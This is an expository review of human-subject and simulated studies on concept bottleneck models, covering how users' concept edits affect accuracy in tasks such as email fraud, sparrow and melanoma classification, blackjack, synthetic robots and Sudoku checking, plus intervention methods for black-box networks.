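Concept-based models are meant to help people predict what a model will answer, notice when it is wrong, and make better decisions than with a black box. One benefit doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a doctor can understand why a model diagnosed melanoma and still accept the diagnosis when it is wrong. Most papers on these models test corrections to concepts without any users. The few experiments with people have found modest gains in accuracy at best, and little evidence that editing concepts increases those gains.

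### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested 705 people in two experiments. In one, 363 people each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with a CBM that used six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply. In the other, 342 people each classified the birds in ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, with the six-concept bird model. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight out of every ten. The table shows how often participants were right with each kind of support.

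| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support helped on the emails, and the differences between them were not significant. Concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong, so this result is less certain than the overall averages.

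Only the two groups that saw concepts classified the sparrows significantly better than unaided people. Neither group did significantly better than the people who saw only the model's answer, so the result doesn't show that the concepts helped. The odds of a correct classification were 1.4 times as high with editable concepts as with the answer alone, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.64).

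About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The others mostly edited sensibly. In the sparrow experiment, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the people who never edited are excluded, accuracy on the sparrows rises to 86%, which is significantly better than the 79% with the model's answer alone (p = 0.049) and also better than the model's own 80%.

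However, this comparison removes people from only one group, and those who ignored the editing feature may have been less motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because the same exclusion had no comparable effect on the emails. But even there, it raised the odds of a correct answer from 1.15 to 1.41 times the odds for people who saw only the model's answer. For the sparrows, the increase was from 1.39 to 1.89 times. Motivation could therefore account for a good part of the gain.

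The team also excluded 209 of the 551 people in the sparrow experiment, 196 of whom had failed an attention check. Of these, 130 were in the group without support and only 9 were in the group with editable concepts. The team suggests that unaided participants were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden in it. If the exclusions mainly removed careless people, they made the unaided group look better and the benefit of support look smaller than it was. To fill the smaller groups, the team stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 participants, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

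Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the model. Two of the researchers, labelling independently, agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts, which supports the idea that the email concepts were harder to judge. But the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the email model detected only 7% of requests to open an attachment. The experiments therefore suggest that these conditions matter but don't test them separately.

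Concepts did not increase trust in the model in either experiment. Agreement that the system could outperform a novice was slightly lower among people who edited concepts than among those who saw only its answer. Less trust is not necessarily a bad result, since the model is wrong one time in five.

### Dermatologists and card players

Studies have found that dermatologists trust concept-based models more and make slightly better diagnoses with them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), explanations in terms of features dermatologists recognise increased their trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

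In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each as melanomas or harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw only an AI system's diagnosis, then judged the same images again with explanations. The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Some of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time, since the explanations always came second.

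The system was a CBM with an extra output layer, which the team also trained on images without concept labels. It was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the team's own test images (86.5% against 83.6%) and nearly as accurate on images from elsewhere (76.9% against 77.1%).

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let users edit the concepts. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs with a CBM that was right about seven of them. The seven people who edited concepts were 78.6% accurate, and the five who didn't were 78.0%. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a benefit or a harm from editing.

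Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 82% of the images where they edited no concepts, but on only 66% of those where they edited any. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that editing prevents people from trusting the model too much. But people may have edited the concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. With an accurate model, people who also saw its concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall benefit of seeing concepts was barely significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), and each group had only 13 people. Letting people edit the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further.

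People's edits usually made the concept values more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how people and models weigh concepts. For example, a dermatologist may correct the feature that matters most for a diagnosis, but the model may give that feature little weight. The exception was the less accurate blackjack model, whose answers improved or stayed the same. Bogani and colleagues point out that users had to edit yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider, which may have confused them.

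Other evidence from medicine is promising but limited. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* identifies six studies of concept-based explanations. In one with 46 participants across six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, which is weaker evidence than better diagnoses would be. In another, seven radiologists used interactive concepts to assess prostate scans, with positive results for both accuracy and trust.

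### How many concepts can people check?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how well people could follow a concept-based explanation. They recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and the screen calculated a score for each of four scene types from their marks. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene type.

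| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row shows how often the highest-scoring scene was the model's answer. Guessing would match the model's answer 25% of the time, and marking every concept correctly would match it every time, because the team used only photographs for which the explanation gave that answer. People's mistakes in recognising concepts therefore removed most of the advantage the explanations could have had over example images, which also took less time.

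Participants then chose how long they wanted explanations to be, knowing that longer ones matched the model more often. Most (82%) chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit is based mainly on people's preferences, because participants' success at predicting the model's output hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts.

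Participants in the experiment had to judge every concept. A model with thousands of concepts could leave users much less to judge by showing only the five that contributed most to a decision, as the tests of small concept budgets assume. But users would then have to trust the model about the concepts it left out.

Newer studies have taken this finding into account in their designs but have not tested it again. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, and Furby and colleagues showed theirs in a scrolling list. Guide Labs' study of Steerling's concept names tested whether people recognise individual concepts, not how many they can use at once.

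### Corrections by an oracle

Researchers usually simulate corrections with a program that sets predicted concepts to their true values, one after another. The program may choose concepts at random or start with those whose predictions are least certain. Researchers then plot accuracy against the number of corrections. Koh and colleagues measured their large improvements on knee X-rays in such a simulation.

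Such a program always answers, correctly and with certainty. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) points out that real people make mistakes and are often uncertain. It introduces a version of CUB in which people gave graded answers, and finds that training on uncertain concept labels may help models handle uncertain corrections.

On CUB, an oracle that uses the species-level labels can correct concepts that are not visible in the photograph. Enough of these corrections effectively give the model the species.

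Real users can fall short of an oracle that supplies the true concept values. In the sparrow experiment, the model's head classified all 59 test photographs correctly when it received the true values of all six concepts. Bogani and colleagues' participants were right 83% of the time when they could edit the concepts, and 88% of the time on the photographs where they edited them.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 600 concept values wrong. Users who change 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones will fix about 30 errors and introduce about 26 new ones. If they leave all their changes in place, about 86 errors remain, whereas an oracle would leave none. Users can still benefit from editing because it shows them how easily the model's answer changes.

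### Robots with a missing concept

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński and colleagues made the simulations more realistic by varying the concepts and the accuracy of the corrections. They created pictures of robots that are either Glorps or Drents, depending on body parts such as knees and feet. Because they wrote the rule that determines a robot's type, they could trace errors to their causes.

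The black box, an ordinary deep network, was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of a plain CBM with three sets of concepts. The "expert" is a simulated user who is right about each concept 80% of the time.

| Concepts | No corrections | Oracle, all concepts | Expert, at most one concept | Expert, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | 84.5% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Incomplete list | 77.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
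| Incomplete list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 52.3% |

With the complete list and an oracle, the CBM beat the black box by 4 points. With the expert, it roughly matched the black box after one correction but fell 2 points behind once the expert had corrected everything. Asking a fallible person for more corrections can therefore make the answer worse.

Which concepts the person gets wrong also matters. A language model that used the images to correct concepts was also right about 80% of the time, but most of its errors concerned the robots' knees, where the CBM most needed correction. Its corrections achieved only 11% of the oracle's improvement, compared with 42% for the expert's.

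Skirzyński and colleagues trace some of the failures to the data. The incomplete concept list replaces "pointy feet" with six specific foot types from the training images, but 40% of the test robots have other types of feet. Corrections can't add a missing concept, and even after an oracle corrected every listed one, the CBM was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

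With CLIP's labels, even true corrections reduced accuracy because of leakage. The model had been using information in its exact scores, which any correction would erase. When the team rounded those scores to "yes" or "no" without correcting any of them, accuracy fell by a similar amount.

Other failures came from the architecture. Three designs that pass extra image information to the head could in principle have made up for the missing foot concept, but none beat the black box:

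- **CEM:** its vectors contained the shape of unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a classifier trained on familiar feet could not read reliably.
- **ProbCBM:** this design represents each concept as a random vector. A correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a standard one for "present" or "absent". For concepts the model can't detect, the two standard vectors are nearly the same, so a correction removes information and adds almost none.
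- **ECBM:** it uses the same image features to predict concepts and labels, and learning incomplete concepts made those features worse. Training without the concept losses raised accuracy by 8 points.

A rule meant to improve a model can also make corrections less useful. The CBM could not detect knees, so forcing it to give them no weight raised its accuracy before corrections. But with this rule, having an oracle correct every concept added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 points without it.

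### Checking Sudoku boards

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested whether concepts help a model do routine work by itself. The task was to check completed Sudoku boards, which are valid if each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once. The model predicts 27 concepts, one for each of these rules. It must be at least 99% accurate on the boards it decides and pass the rest to a person, who can check individual concepts instead of the whole board. The measure is:

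work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

Without human help, the plain CBM decided 79.8% of the boards and the black box 2.6%. When a person checked up to three concepts on each board the CBM had left undecided, the work saved rose to 81.9%. When the person checked all the concepts on those boards, the CBM decided 88.5% of the boards, but the checking took 14% of the work, so the work saved was 74.5%.

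Small error rates per concept add up quickly across a board. If each of the 27 concepts is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. When the images were too coarse for the handwritten digits to be read easily, the CBM's saving without help fell to 58.8%.

The team traces another loss to the models' heads. The heads of the plain CBM, ProbCBM and ECBM remained uncertain about boards that broke only a few rules, even after a person had checked every concept. The CEM's head was more certain and saved 86.1% of the work when a person checked every concept.

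The black box had a harder learning problem because it had only 1,000 boards to learn from, while the concept models also had 27 concept labels for each board. A fairer black-box baseline would learn from the same concept labels but would not have to compute its answer from them. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar results for tasks such as document checking, where many separate requirements must all be met.

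### Correcting a black box

Users can correct concepts in a model without a bottleneck too. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this in three steps:

1. **Find the concepts.** They train a probe q to predict concepts from a black box's internal features z.
2. **Edit the features.** When a user supplies concept values c′, the method looks for new features z′ that agree with them but stay close to the original features.
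3. **Recalculate the answer.** The rest of the network uses z′ in place of z.

The second step minimises:

λ × concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

A larger λ makes the new features agree more closely with the user's correction.

Suppose a chest X-ray has features z = (1, 1), and the probe computes its score for "fracture" as z₁ + z₂ − 3. The score is −1, so the probe predicts no fracture. A doctor sees a fracture and corrects the prediction, and the method changes the features just enough to raise the score to +1, which gives (2, 2). If the rest of the network computes 2z₁ − z₂, its output rises from 1 to 2. If it computes z₁ − z₂, the correction leaves the output at 0.

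To make a black box respond to corrections, Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the part of the network after z so that it predicts labels better from corrected features. The fine-tuning needs only a small set of images with concept labels and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. They call the average fall in prediction error after corrections the model's intervenability.

They tested this on two collections of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect any abnormal finding. Corrections did not help an ordinary black box, but a fine-tuned one improved with corrections and outperformed a CBM. On MIMIC-CXR, the larger test and the one they focus on, the fine-tuned black box was also ahead before any corrections, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.765. Corrections to a post-hoc CBM helped only slightly, had no effect or did harm.

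The advantage depends on how complete the concepts are. On artificial data whose concepts contained everything relevant to the label, the CBM and the fine-tuned black box responded about equally well. When relevant concepts were missing, the black boxes did better.

Espinosa Zarlenga's later experiment also suggests that a model doesn't need a bottleneck to respond to corrections. An ordinary network did so after being trained with some of its internal values overwritten. But being able to correct a model doesn't explain its answer. The probe's concepts describe the black box's features without determining its answer, so a doctor who reads them still can't see why the model gave its diagnosis.

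Laguna and colleagues also used an oracle for the corrections, which helps unusually well on their X-ray task. An X-ray with a fracture has an abnormal finding almost by definition, so the true concepts nearly determine the label. To find out whether doctors would benefit, researchers would have to compare a fine-tuned black box with a CBM on a harder diagnosis and have doctors make the corrections.
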